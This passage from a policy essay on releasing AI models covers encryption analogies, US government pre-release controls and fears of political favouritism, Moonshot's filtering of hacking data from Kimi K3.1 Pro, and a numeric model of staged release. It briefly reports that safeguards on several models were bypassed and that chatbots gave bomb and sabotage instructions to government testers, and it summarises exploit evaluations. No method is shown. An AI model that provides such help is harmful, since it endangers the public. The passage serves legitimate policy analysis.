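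### Where the comparison breaks down

Encryption favours the weaker side to an unusual degree. One extra bit in a key adds almost no work for the user and doubles the work of anyone trying every key, so an ordinary laptop can protect a file from the NSA. No similar advantage for the weaker side is known in AI. When a ministry and a newspaper run the same model, the one that can afford more runs usually gets more out of it. Wide access to AI wouldn't give citizens the near-equality with the state that wide access to encryption gave them in one narrow matter, keeping information secret.

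Encryption is also practically free to use, whereas every answer from an AI model takes chips and electricity. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, the memory of 44 home computers with 32 gigabytes each, so a citizens' group would have to rent machines to run it.

The computers that run advanced AI are concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. A government can easily find a large data centre and tell its owner whom to serve. By contrast, Zimmermann needed only one computer to write the encryption program PGP, and officials could not have found every copy.

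But the government's technical lead is much shorter this time. The NSA kept some of its methods to itself for more than a decade, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that the best open-weight model for hacking performs as well as closed ones did half a year earlier. The Chinese companies that publish many of these models don't need Washington's permission. Graylin and Rosenwasser, two policy researchers, argue that export controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading but that the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition. The history of encryption supports the first claim but is less informative about the second, because nobody in the 1990s could cut off a cipher in use, whereas Anthropic switched off two models for every customer in one evening.

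### The fight over government control of releases

Critics from across American politics think the government already has what amounts to a licensing system for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order, though officially voluntary, set up compulsory approval in practice. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. The company had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved the release.

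The legal basis for such controls is weak. Just Security, an online law journal, published the argument that a compulsory permit without a statute behind it would immediately face trouble in court. Commerce used its existing export powers instead, but Lawfare questioned whether using an American model from abroad counts as an "export". The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it. Even so, a legally doubtful order can achieve its purpose before a judge reviews it. The June controls lasted 18 days, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days over Anthropic's other dispute.

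The most serious charge is that officials can use a power to delay or withhold models to reward friends and punish critics. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out its Democratic counterpart. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while letting a rival company in which his family has invested release its own. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, warns of a subtler danger, that an official who can block a company's revenue can ask for favours, and a reasonable request for a safety test may later become a request about what the model is allowed to say.

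The evidence that this has already happened is mixed. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that the method for getting round Anthropic's safeguards also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government left alone. In August Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in the separate dispute over military use. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, Calvert (2026) thinks that case shows the harm officials do when they make flimsy security claims against a company and attack it on social media. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) called the government's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst. On the other side, OpenAI still had to wait despite its better relationship with the administration. The appeals court saw no retaliation in the Pentagon's decision,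 and Conner allows that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way.

Favouritism would be hard to prove from a few cases. Suppose a regulator reviews four models, two from companies that have criticised the president and two from companies that have praised him, and delays two. If politics played no part, both delays would still fall on the critics one time in six. With eight models, four of them from critics, and four delays, the chance that every delay falls on a critic drops to 1 in 70. At the present pace of releases, outsiders might need a year or more to collect enough cases, and they can't start while the rules and the reasons for each delay stay secret. But companies can change their behaviour without proof. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

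Defenders of government control argue first that the models are dangerous. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, cites a November report in which Government Accountability Office investigators posed as attackers. Each of four leading chatbots gave them usable instructions for setting off a bomb and sabotaging the power grid in under 12 hours. CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* treats it as settled that the government, not the companies, will decide which models are too dangerous. It attributes the improvised use of export controls and risk designations to the lack of a federal AI law. Whether officials act under rules that bind them remains an open question.

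Kornbluh wants Congress to write those rules. Independent testers would check models before release, expert agencies would have six months to set standards, and default rules would apply if the agencies missed the deadline. Citizens could sue to enforce the law. This would make favouritism harder, since a company could point to a published standard and a date. It would also cost money. Kornbluh puts the budget of the government's AI testing centre at about $10 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the Food and Drug Administration's oversight of drugs. An independent agency would give less protection than it once did, because the Supreme Court now lets the president fire the heads of most such agencies at will. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress.

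*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent rulings leave the US federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. American courts faced a similar question in the 1990s, when researchers sued for the right to publish encryption code, and some judges agreed that code was speech.

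All of these proposals apply when a model is released. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses that the public can't see. A rule that only delays the public version would leave an agency free to use the same model in secret during the delay, when its lead over citizens is largest.

### Opening a model without its dangerous skill

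A developer could avoid much of this argument if it could publish a model without the skills that help criminals. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Its engineers had noticed that their models became better at hacking as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach them. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the engineers traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success. They removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with the security material and tasks left in.

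The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The version trained with the security data succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version on 81 per cent and the older Kimi K3 on 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Training had therefore added 57.2 points since K3, and removing the security data reversed only 9.5 of them, or one-sixth.

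The most likely explanation is that most of the hacking skill comes from being good at programming. A model that can follow what a program does can often see where it goes wrong, so removing the rest of the hacking skill would probably have made the published model worse at programming. It would also have hurt defenders, who need the same skill to find holes in their own software.

That restraint made little difference to attackers. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, also open-weight, scored 85.7 per cent by Moonshot's count, so a criminal who wanted a model better at hacking could download that instead. One company's restraint protects people only if its rivals show the same restraint or are further behind. Another Chinese company, Z.ai, delayed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 because of the hacking risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI.

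The 81 per cent is hard to compare with other tests. Kimi K3 solved a third of Moonshot's tasks, but when American and British government testers tried it on 41 tasks from the ExploitBench benchmark, it never achieved the most severe kind of attack. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. On a simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps and the best American models 28.5, according to NIST. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying. Moonshot's tasks supply a hint, which may make them easier, so K3.1 Pro is probably less dangerous than its score suggests, but still far ahead of K3.

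Moonshot's other safeguard was a rule about timing. The company says open weights shouldn't advance what attackers can do, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. In practice this is staged access, because customers of closed models get a head start of at least three months on people who download the weights.

Removing data may work better for biology, because a model can program very well without having learned how to handle a virus. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered texts on dangerous biology out of a fairly small model's training data, and the model still lacked that knowledge after 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining. A user could still paste the missing facts into a question, so even in biology the method slows attackers but doesn't stop them. Maier suggests that other developers publish the same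 comparison of models trained with and without the data, which would show regulators which skills a developer can remove and which come with general ability.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company has built a model that can read a million bank records and work out who paid whom, and can also find security flaws in the software that stores them. Auditors, reporters and detectives would use it to expose corruption, and thieves would use it to steal data. The company has to choose one of the five arrangements, and it can only guess at the numbers it needs to make that choice.

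Let one unit be what the public loses by waiting a month for the model. The guesses are as follows.

- **Harm:** if everyone gets the model at once, attackers do 40 units more damage than they could with tools they already have. With open weights it is 60, because users can strip out the safeguards.
- **Repairs:** each month in which defenders have the model and the public doesn't removes a tenth of the remaining harm.
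- **Loss of checks:** each month in which the executive has the model and the public doesn't brings a 1 per cent chance of a lasting abuse of power, such as ruining an opposition party before an election. The abuse would cost 200 units, so each month costs 2. Giving oversight bodies the model on the same day halves that.

Defenders get a two-month head start, and security agencies are among them. Under the government-first arrangement, agencies also get access a month before the other defenders, and during that month they repair nothing outside the government.

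| Arrangement | Harm | Delay | Loss of checks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government first, then defenders | 32.4 | 3 | 6 | 41.4 |
| Defenders first | 32.4 | 2 | 4 | 38.4 |
| Everyone at once | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Open weights at once | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Defenders first, with equal access for oversight bodies | 32.4 | 2 | 2 | 36.4 |

On these guesses the last option is best, but it beats an immediate general release by only 3.6 units. A general release would become the better choice if the chance of an abuse rose from 1 to 2.8 per cent a month, or if the added harm fell from 40 units to 21. The added harm would easily fall that far if an open-weight model with similar skills were already available, and the wait would then delay public access by two months while protecting hardly anyone.

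The speed of repair is the guess most likely to be wrong. The head start is worthwhile only if defenders remove more than about 5 per cent of the harm each month. Anthropic's own dashboard showed 12 per cent of reported flaws repaired about seven months after its programme began, which is under 2 per cent a month. At that speed the best option in the table comes to 42.6, and the company should release the model to everyone at once. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because many of those flaws were reported late in the period, which left little time to repair them. It would be much higher if maintainers first repaired the few flaws that attackers go on to use. The company should therefore find out how quickly its partners repair those few flaws before it settles on a head start.

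The loss of checks matters more for how long the head start should last. Under the same guesses, the head start with the lowest total loss is three months without oversight access and seven months with it, where the loss is 33.1. Seven months is about how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, after which waiting no longer protects anyone. A government that wants companies to hold models back for longer could therefore make a better case by giving its auditors the model on the first day.
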